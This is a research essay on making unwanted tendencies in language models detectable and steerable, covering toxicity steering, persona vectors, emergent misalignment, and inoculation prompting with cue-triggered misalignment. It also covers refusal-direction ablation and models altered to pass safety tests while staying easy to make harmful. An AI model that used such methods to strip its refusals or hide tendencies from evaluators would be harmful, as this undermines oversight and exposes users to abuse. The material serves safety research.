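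## Can an unwanted tendency be made easier to detect and turn down?

A removable module suits a subject such as virology, because a developer can label the documents that teach it. Rudeness, flattery and malice have no such obvious source. A developer who can't keep such a tendency out of a model might be able to give it a clean direction, so that an operator can detect it early and turn it down. The most direct evidence for this idea comes from Li and colleagues, who deliberately trained language models on abusive text.

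### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues argue that a model which rarely sees toxic text will entangle toxicity with more common properties, so steering against toxicity disturbs those properties too. In the toy transformers described earlier, extra data reduced the entanglement of rare features towards the average for the others, which was about 0.8. The theoretical minimum for that model was 0.43, so the rare features were still far from having separate directions.

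They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Each version was trained on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. General knowledge barely changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8%, and models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognizing toxic statements.

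Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head to detect toxicity. In the model with 25% 4chan text, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average than in the clean model, and more heads reached high accuracy. Li and colleagues describe this as a less entangled representation, but they measured only how easily a classifier could detect toxicity. Unlike the toy experiment, this one did not measure how much a feature's direction overlapped with others.

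### What steering achieved

The steering shifted the activations of the 30 heads that detected toxicity best, at one of three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxigen tests what a model writes about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts uses sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Language loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

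| Model | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

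Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. Weak steering reduced that model's Toxigen score by 33 points but the clean model's by only 5, and raised the loss by 0.03 in both cases. The clean model needed strong steering to get close to the same score, and this raised its loss by 0.28.

The advantage shrinks under heavier steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar toxicity at similar losses. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, more than twice the increase in the clean model. A less entangled direction should have made the same amount of steering less harmful. Perhaps the same setting steers one model more strongly than the other, but we can't tell from the published figures.

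Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% abuse and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

The toxic text also helped with methods other than steering. When the prompt asked for respectful, unbiased text, the clean model's Toxigen score fell to 32.1 and the 4chan model's to 29.1. Ordinary fine-tuning gained very little from the toxic text, with scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. Preference training with DPO gained much more, with scores of 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 4chan model, at almost the same language loss. Because DPO changes the weights, the improvement stays in the model when someone else runs it.

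Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. It succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these figures to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two steered models is 15 requests, which could easily be due to chance. Strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model's language, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote poorly.

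The experiments did not test how quickly fine-tuning would make a detoxified model toxic again. They also did not test steering the models towards toxicity, which is the obvious thing for a malicious user with the weights to try. The models were small, and toxicity was the only tendency tested.

### Character traits as directions

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the method to character traits with *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is again a difference of averages. An operator can use it to weaken a trait, for example after fine-tuning has made a model more flattering than intended.

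The vector can also be used for detection. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that activations at the last token of a prompt, measured along the vector, can predict how strongly the model will show a trait before it starts its reply. An operator could in principle block or reroute replies predicted to show the trait strongly, which would be gentler than steering every conversation.

Later researchers made ten vectors from the Big Five, a standard model of human personality, one for each end of each scale. They found they could combine traits by adding their vectors. This gives finer control, although entanglement still limits how independently an operator can adjust two traits.

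### The directions behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow bad behavior can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and compared the features before and after the bad training on 44 test questions. They steered the model along each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and found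 that ten had a strong effect on misbehaviour.

The most powerful feature was active on speech by morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give that advice, along with the character's other habits.

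The toxic persona feature was also a good warning sign. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It had already risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas tests of the model's answers first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

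These are the clearest cases so far of a known direction revealing a problem that a behavioural test missed. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and had a set of questions that provoked it. A developer looking for a new kind of misbehaviour would have to work out which of 2.1 million features to monitor.

Monitoring a single feature would not be enough even for this problem. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering it along a sarcasm feature made it state more falsehoods. Turning down only the toxic persona feature might therefore leave the false statements in place.

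### Turning the persona down in other models

Other researchers soon found similar directions elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that different kinds of bad training produce converging directions, which is encouraging for an operator who can't know in advance what a customer's data will contain.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 16.7% and 35.0% of their answers misaligned. Steering along one feature of Gemma 3 27B made 62.1% of its answers misaligned without any harmful training. Steering along random features with similar changes in activity had almost no effect, so damage from steering alone does not explain the result.

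Suppression also worked, and some of the best results came from strengthening good features that the bad training had weakened. After training on bad medical advice, 22.9% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers were misaligned. Strengthening a feature associated with the assistant's role reduced that to 1.7%. Strengthening a feature for warnings about safety and consent reduced Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 20.7% to 2.5%, and strengthening one for polite uncertainty reduced Gemma 2 9B's from 27.5% to 1.3%.

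OpenAI found the same pattern in a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Many of the features that could realign a misaligned model had little power to misalign an aligned one, which makes them attractive as safety controls.

In two of Vetter and colleagues' models, however, the feature that was best at causing misalignment failed to correct it across all the subjects. How much a feature's activity had changed during bad training didn't predict how well it worked for steering either, so researchers had to test the candidates one by one. Even successful steering did not reduce the share of incoherent answers, which bad training had also increased.

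A developer might try to eliminate these personas by filtering the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and a good deal of sarcasm and political opinion. They consider targeted filtering a promising complement to later defences. But a filter that caught all such material would also discard much fiction and commentary. It's also unclear which of the documents a filter should remove, because fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment.

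### Supplying the trait during training

Developers can also use persona vectors during fine-tuning. In *preventative steering*, a developer pushes the model *towards* the unwanted trait while fine-tuning it, then stops when training ends. The finished model shows less of the trait than if the developer had fine-tuned it without steering.

The reason is that training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions differ from the examples. In a simplified case, the model either flatters or doesn't, and every training example flatters. The training signal is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to flattery. If steering raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the signal falls to a ninth of its earlier strength. The model can still learn whatever else the examples contain, but they do little to strengthen its tendency to flatter.

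Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this in a more general form. When a developer trains a model π₀ to earn a reward r without straying too far from where it began, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here y is a response to the prompt x, and β sets how strongly training penalizes change from the starting model π₀. If the reward r favours flattery as well as helpfulness, the exponential term makes flattering responses more likely. The developer can subtract a flattery score from r, remove the flattering examples, or temporarily make π₀ flattering enough that training doesn't make it more so.

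Bhalla and colleagues tested these options on Llama-3.1 8B by planting traits in 5% of its training data. The traits included overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness and a habit of bringing up goblins. The untreated model mentioned goblins in half its answers on one set of tests. Steering during training, correcting the reward and adding a prompt that asked for the trait all reduced the traits substantially. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which show throughout a response.

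For visible habits such as bold type and emoji, token removal and reward correction gave the best results. Filtering can therefore work well even for a tendency, if it appears in a few identifiable words. Steering and prompting are more useful for other tendencies.

The same work shows how a developer might detect a tendency before the model acquires it. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset, and predicted which features training would make more active. For broad groups of features, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how activity changed. The predictions also revealed that Dolci often rewarded answering unsafe requests, and the model trained on it scored lower on safety.

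### Tying a tendency to a cue

A cue in the text can serve a similar purpose to a direction. In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled pretraining text for toxicity. In one version they added a numerical score to each passage, and in the other a sentence stating whether it was toxic. When using the model, the operator starts the prompt with the label for harmless text, and the model continues with harmless text.

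Li and colleagues included both versions in their comparison. The labels reduced Toxigen scores from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but Real Toxicity Prompts scores fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Language loss rose by 0.11 and 0.13, more than with weak steering. Li and colleagues suggest that so many artificial labels distort what the model learns about ordinary language.

*Inoculation prompting* needs no labels in pretraining. A developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Two teams introduced the method in 2025, one led by Wichers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other team (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Afterwards the model answered other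 questions in English, but often still in capitals.

They then fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating, and on eccentric tastes in art and music, each of which normally causes emergent misalignment. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost completely prevented it in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code. The wording had to name the problem, since a similar instruction about code that didn't mention any flaws gave no protection.

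Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting beyond small experiments, in production training that rewards models for solving tasks and where models can learn to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that inoculation prompting reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%.

### When the cue comes back

If training ties a trait to an instruction, the trait may return whenever the model meets that instruction or a similar one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether this happens with inoculation and with two simpler remedies, diluting bad training data with good data and fine-tuning on good data afterwards.

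In the plainest example, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison and the other dishes were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Insecure code had a larger effect. When it made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Training on good examples afterwards worked better than diluting the insecure code. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the coding cue fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely, but they tested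 it with the standard questions, which don't contain the cue.

Inoculation gave the most striking results. One dataset taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question came in a particular format. Models trained on it without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models by training them with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without that instruction. The rate was nearly 100% when the test included it, far above the 31% for models that were never inoculated.

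Similar instructions also brought the persona back in some of these models, including one to be funny when roleplaying and even one *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for instructions very close to the original. Developers have no established way to tell in advance how broad a range of instructions will bring the persona back.

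Inoculation localizes the trait to certain prompts instead of certain weights. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls whether the trait appears, and may not know it.

Inoculation leaves less misalignment for later instructions to bring out when a model trains on its own responses, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the inoculation instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own responses. With a longer inoculation prompt, training on their own responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

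### Predicting which cues will work

It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked at activations instead. They inoculated two Qwen models against several kinds of bad advice, tried many prompts on them, and recorded the activations just before each answer began. They then measured how closely these activations matched the average of those during the inoculated training.

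The 7-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. That prompt asks for malice, so some of the increase is obedience, but less direct prompts also raised the rate. A prompt's internal similarity to the training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment it caused, compared with 0.67 for similarity in wording. In a separate test with a habit of writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for internal similarity and −0.24 for wording.

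An operator could use this measure to find dangerous prompts before release, or to flag them as they arrive. Kwon and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation, in two sizes of one model and for two behaviours. Still, the result suggests that a trait hidden behind a cue can be fairly easy to detect from inside the model, even when ordinary tests of its answers would find nothing.

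### A trait the developer can throw away

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a removable set of weights. They first train a small LoRA adapter only on the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task, whose examples contain both good and bad behaviour. Because the first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

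This resembles the reserved weights of gradient routing, except that the developer fills the disposable part in advance. It also works when no prompt can bring out the trait. In one test, the training data consisted entirely of French text in a cipher the model hadn't learned. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't produce the cipher on request. With an adapter already trained on the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning to encipher it. Adapters also kept a safety-trained model from picking up hate speech, which it had refused to produce when prompted.

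In three tests where inoculation prompts had left unexpected triggers, the researchers found no such triggers when they used the simplest kind of adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none that made these models behave significantly worse than the original model. This is what we would expect if the trait depended on the adapter, which had been removed.

Across nine tests in five families of models, the simple adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved wanted traits less well than inoculation prompting did. More elaborate versions preserved more of the wanted traits but brought back some of the triggers. The averages have wide margins of error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Riché and colleagues used prompts to look for surviving traits and did not measure how quickly further training would restore suppressed ones.

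### How narrow steering can now be

Steering itself has become more selective. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, begin with words associated with a property, such as insults for toxicity. Each word corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write it. Locus measures how much of each attention head's output it can rebuild from a few of these directions:

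explained share = 1 − ‖Y − UC‖² / ‖Y‖²

Y contains the head's outputs, U contains the word directions, and C contains the amount of each direction that gives the best fit. The method selects only heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which make up at most 5.1% of all heads. Within those heads, it steers only along the chosen word directions.

The table compares this with ordinary steering at every layer. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, here the openings of Wikipedia articles.

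| Model | Toxic answers: unsteered → ordinary steering → Locus | Perplexity: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% → 6.0% → 2.0% | 7.2 → 8.2 → 8.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1% → 4.2% → 2.6% | 10.7 → 12.0 → 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.2% → 2.8% → 2.0% | 9.4 → 11.2 → 14.3 |

Locus reduced toxicity by 85% to 92% and changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.1 points, but it made the models less fluent. Llama was affected most, with its perplexity rising by half. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this side effect. Altering fewer parts of a model doesn't guarantee less damage, since Locus has to alter those parts more strongly.

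The method did less well on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. On a scale of 0 to 100, it reduced DeepSeek's score from 57.0 to 14.9 but nearly doubled the model's perplexity. Mistral's score fell only from 66.5 to 52.0, and Llama's rose from 80.9 to 83.8. Ordinary steering didn't help Llama either. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that Locus depends on the property showing in word choice. Insults show in this way, but a model can agree with a user's mistake in ordinary words.

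They also found that many heads contain enough information to detect a property, while only a few contribute strongly to expressing it. The best place to watch for a tendency may therefore differ from the best place to turn it down, so an operator can use one signal to decide when to steer and another to steer. In toxicity tests reported in *GAPS* (2026), methods that steered only when the preceding text called for it harmed fluency less than constant steering did, for the same reduction in toxicity.

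### What the operator gains and what remains

An operator that runs the model on its own machines gets a warning before some kinds of misbehaviour appear, and a control it can adjust for each conversation. The control now strongly reduces toxicity and leaves general knowledge almost unchanged, but it is unreliable for sycophancy.

Steering leaves the tendency in the weights at full strength. If the developer of the 4chan model published it, downloaders would start with a Toxigen score of 49.5, not the 16.3 achieved with steering. Preference training, inoculation and disposable adapters change the published model itself, so they are more useful to a developer who plans to release it. Inoculated models can still show the trait when given the right cue. Disposable adapters come closest to keeping a tendency out, but a relearning test would be needed to measure how close.

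## Does localization make a capability or tendency easier to exploit?

An operator who makes a model more civil by subtracting a toxicity direction has also found a way to make it more abusive. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which proposes a method for building steering directions, acknowledges that someone could apply a safety direction with the opposite sign. The general argument against localization runs as follows:

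1. A control that works in one direction also works in the other.
2. Concentrating a disposition in one place makes the control cheaper to find and use.
3. Therefore, anyone who can reach a model's internals gains as much from localization as the defender does.

Each premise holds only in some cases. Even when both hold, the conclusion depends on what attackers could do without localization and on whether the defender deletes the disposition before they attack.

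### Does a control work both ways?

Localizing refusal makes it easier to exploit. Arditi and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by ablating the refusal direction, and made them refuse harmless ones by adding it. OpenAI's assistant features are a counterexample, since many could correct a misaligned model but could do little to misalign an aligned one. We don't know whether localizing toxicity makes it easier to exploit, because Li and colleagues only steered their models away from it.

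Adding a direction that accurately detects a concept can make a model express *less* of that concept, although researchers often choose directions for how well they detect a concept and assume that adding them will strengthen it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report this inversion in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, after testing directions in the attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Activations in later heads also shifted as if the concept were absent, which the researchers treat as a sign of the inversion, not its explanation. Using an internal measurement to decide which directions to reverse improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

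An operator who trusts a good detector may therefore steer a model the wrong way. But the inversion doesn't protect against attackers, because they can try both signs and keep whichever works.

### Does concentration make the control cheaper?

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to strengthen by steering. Steering towards complicated formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, often failed. This supports the second premise, since the harmful tendencies seem to have their own coherent directions. But the distance between a direction's positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering along it worked, so a more distinct tendency is not necessarily easier to control.

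*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features far from others in activation space needed strong steering, while features in crowded regions responded to weak steering, which could also activate their neighbours. On this evidence, a disentangled direction lets an attacker control a model with fewer side effects, but not necessarily with weaker steering. In the 4chan model that Li and colleagues trained, however, the supposedly cleaner toxicity direction also responded more strongly to weak steering.

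*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a harmful tendency can be very easy to bring out. The researchers made altered versions of three small models that passed every static safety test about as well as the originals. Static tests observe a model without changing it, and these included harmful requests, harmless questions, and a classifier for signs of danger in the activations. Jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing, showed no consistent difference either.

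The researchers then made small changes to the models' activations and, separately, fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. Each pair of figures in the table lists the original model first and the altered version second.

| Model | Harmful requests answered after a small internal change | Fine-tuning steps until the model answered 80% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% → 54% | 10 → 5 |
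| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 86% | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% → 82% | 25 → 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of requests, so the altered models were not just fragile in general. The altered Llama was also easier to attack from outside. An automated search for text that defeats refusal succeeded on 52% of 25 requests, compared with 16% for the original.

These models show that a model can pass ordinary safety tests even though a small internal change would make it harmful, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such models. Jiang and colleagues ran the same internal tests on four released models that had been through safety training and found no large gap in any of them. The clearest sign of a gap was in Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push along a harmful direction and 8 after a random push.

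Jiang and colleagues recommend that auditors observe a model's answers, but also change its activations and weights and compare the effects with those of random changes. Developers and anyone assessing an open-weight model can do this, but an auditor who can only send prompts cannot.

Even the original models, in which nobody had deliberately made harmful behaviour easy to reach, began to behave harmfully within 25 steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so saving 5 to 20 steps is worth almost nothing to an attacker. The difference between the original and altered models is much larger when the attacker changes activations, but anyone who can do that can usually fine-tune the model too.

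### Steering that weakens safety by accident

A control can also help attackers who have no access to it. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where operators steer a hosted model for harmless reasons and attackers can only send it text. One kind of steering was meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests, and the other made it answer in JSON, a common format for structured data.

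In Llama-3 8B, the first kind of steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. In Llama-2 7B, JSON steering increased the share of correctly formatted answers from 61% to 74%, but harmful answers also rose from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the first kind of steering, and 89% with JSON steering.

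Steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where Qi and colleagues had found that safety training has most of its effect. Steering a model to open with a bracket, as JSON requires, also makes it less likely to open with the apology that often begins a refusal.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, traced such effects to entanglement. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion weights towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and flattery. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. If v is the steering vector, m its strength and r the refusal direction, then steering changes the refusal reading by

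m (v · r)

For example, if v · r = −0.2 and the strength is 10, the reading falls by 2. In every model except the smallest, the similarity between v and r explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one of the jailbreaks. The effect did not follow from the trait's meaning. Steering a model towards coordinating with other AI systems made it harder to jailbreak, even though that trait sounds worrying.

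Removing the part of v that overlapped with r reduced these effects by only about 15% to 25% in most of the models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, reduced them much more by learning which direction in a steering vector caused the damage and ablating it from the vector itself.

They chose this direction so that the steered model would keep the intended trait without refusing fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones than it did before steering. The table gives the highest attack success rate for each model.

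| Steering | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 59.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard refusal direction removed from the vector | 35.9% | 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 20.3% | 8.3% |

Here localization helps the defender, because the operator can find the harmful part of a steering vector and remove it. But the operator first has to know there is a problem. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector as a change to the model and repeat their safety tests whenever they alter it.

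### Do attackers gain as much as defenders?

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that can isolate the refusal-related parts of a steering vector, and shows that removing them makes a model comply with harmful requests more often. It also gives the standard reply to the dual-use argument, which is that misusing the method requires access to the model's activations, and anyone with that access already has more direct ways to remove safeguards, including fine-tuning.

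Much of the evidence supports this reply. Qi and colleagues compromised a GPT model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to recover "unlearned" facts without knowing where the model stored them. If a disposition is only suppressed, an attacker can restore it whether it sits in one direction or is scattered across the network. In that case, localization saves the attacker some work but doesn't make new attacks possible.

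The reply assumes that steering is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that vectors derived from a narrow task could cause misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, and that the harmful answers were more actionable than those of fine-tuned models. The reply also assumes that fine-tuning will stay easy, but if developers find ways to make models resist it, a localized safeguard will matter more to attackers. In a test that Young cites, ablating refusal succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on versions of Llama-3.1 8B with defences against harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

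Localization most clearly favors the defender when the defender deletes the localized module. If that module held nearly all of the capability, an attacker can't restore the capability by reversing a sign, because almost nothing remains to amplify. Localizing a safeguard favors the attacker, who can delete a localized refusal mechanism after the model is released.

### Compliance is not competence

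A model may still be bad at a task after someone removes its refusals. Young makes this point by citing *Ablating Safety*, in which Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026) ablated a refusal direction in three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

These two numbers come from different sets of requests. The security tasks were authorized defensive work, such as repairing vulnerable code, and the original models refused only 17% of them, so removing refusal could not have raised their scores much. There were ten unsafe requests, and the researchers recorded whether a model gave a procedural answer, not whether the answer would have worked. The result shows that compliance can rise sharply without much gain in useful skill, but it doesn't show that the models were incompetent at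 the harmful tasks they newly accepted.

The sample is also small. Three models each answered ten requests, so unsafe compliance rose from about 3 of 30 answers to 14. The security score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the middle-sized model and from 0.39 to 0.54 in the largest, so it must have fallen in the smallest. Fine-tuning on authorized security tasks improved competence far more than removing refusal did. It raised the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13.

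In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and skill on the same task. They asked three Qwen coding models to add a well-known database vulnerability to secure programs from two collections. The altered programs could serve as training examples for tools that detect such flaws. They then removed the models' refusals and asked again.

| Model size (weights) | Refused originally | Succeeded after removal of refusal |
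|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Almost never | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5–73% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The smallest model was willing to comply even before refusal was removed, but it usually failed. The largest refused every request, although it could carry out nearly all of them. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusal releases capabilities a model already has but cannot add new ones.

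An incompetent model may therefore be fairly safe without its refusals, but this offers little reassurance as models keep getting more capable. The task was also easy, since it involved a textbook vulnerability. Models of this size might still fail at harder attacks, and competence at those might appear only in larger models.

A developer also can't count on an attack to damage the model. Young cites work by Nikolić and colleagues in which jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of answers by up to 92%. But ablating the refusal direction did little general damage to the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Eliminating the capability is more dependable because a model that has stopped refusing still can't use knowledge it doesn't have.

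### When a more toxic model does less harm on average

An increase in a model's underlying tendency toward everyday harms, such as insults, is not necessarily a loss, because most people may use the model only with the operator's steering switched on. This differs from the dual-use argument, in which any increase in an underlying tendency is a loss.

The experiment by Li and colleagues provides the numbers for a rough calculation. With weak steering, the clean model's toxicity score on Toxigen was 36.30 and the 4chan model's was 16.25, an advantage of 20.05 for the 4chan model. Without steering the scores were 41.40 and 49.50, an advantage of 8.10 for the clean one. Suppose that a share p of use escapes the steering. The average scores are then

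clean model: 36.30 (1 − p) + 41.40 p

4chan model: 16.25 (1 − p) + 49.50 p

The 4chan model is less toxic on average as long as 20.05 (1 − p) is greater than 8.10 p, or

p < 20.05 / (20.05 + 8.10) ≈ 71%

If a tenth of use were outside the operator's control, the clean model would average 36.8 and the 4chan model 19.6. On this benchmark, the operator could lose control of most use and still get a lower average from the 4chan model.

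The break-even share is much lower on Real Toxicity Prompts, the other benchmark in the same experiment. The 4chan model's advantage with weak steering was only 4.74 and its disadvantage without steering was 14.93, so the break-even share is 4.74 / (4.74 + 14.93), or about 24%. An operator would need to know what kind of text people ask for before relying on either benchmark's figure.

Both calculations also assume that people who escape the steering leave the model as it is, but some would steer it towards abuse. If weak steering worked equally well in reverse, it would raise the 4chan model's Toxigen score from 49.50 to 82.75 and the clean model's from 41.40 to 46.50. The 4chan model's disadvantage would grow from 8.10 to 36.25, and the break-even share would fall from 71% to 36%. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much the answer depends on the first premise.

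For rare catastrophic misuse, the calculation fails altogether. Let B be the harm that localization prevents in an average steered use, and L the extra harm it allows in an average use that escapes. Localization pays while

p < B / (B + L)

Insults can occur in any conversation, so B is substantial for toxicity. Hardly anyone wants to build a biological weapon, and those who do will try hardest to escape the steering. Steering everyone else prevents almost none of this harm, so B is close to zero, while L could be enormous. If B were 0.001 and L were 1,000, localization would be worthwhile only if fewer than one use in a million escaped. Averages are a poor guide when one successful misuse could outweigh everything else, so a developer should prefer elimination for such capabilities.

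### How access changes the balance

On a hosted model, only the operator can add or delete a direction, and outsiders can only send text. The conclusion of the dual-use argument therefore mostly fails here, and p may be small. Attackers can still benefit indirectly, because the right text can move activations along a harmful direction, and an operator can weaken refusal while steering for something else.

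A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the training examples but not the activations, so they can't steer the model along a disposition's direction, and they don't need to know where the disposition sits to exploit it. The operator can use that knowledge, for example to check whether training makes a feature like OpenAI's toxic persona more active. Limiting how long a customer can train would give little protection, since all three of Jiang and colleagues' original models became harmful within 25 steps.

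Repairing the customer's model afterwards may not be enough either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested two remedies on models that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow training. The misalignment score was still 50.4 after steering and 40.8 after fine-tuning on harmless data, so neither remedy removed the behaviour completely. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the operator can still refuse to run the customer's model.

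Anyone who steals a model's weights gets every control the operator had. Thieves who can steal and run one of the largest models probably have the resources to fine-tune it, so a ready-made direction for changing its behavior saves them little work. A module that the operator keeps for approved users is far more useful to them, because they don't have to find data and train the model themselves.

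When a developer publishes the weights, downloaders could steer the 4chan model towards civility, but the developer couldn't make them. The operator's steering no longer protects anyone, so p is effectively 1 and the 4chan model would be the worse one to release.

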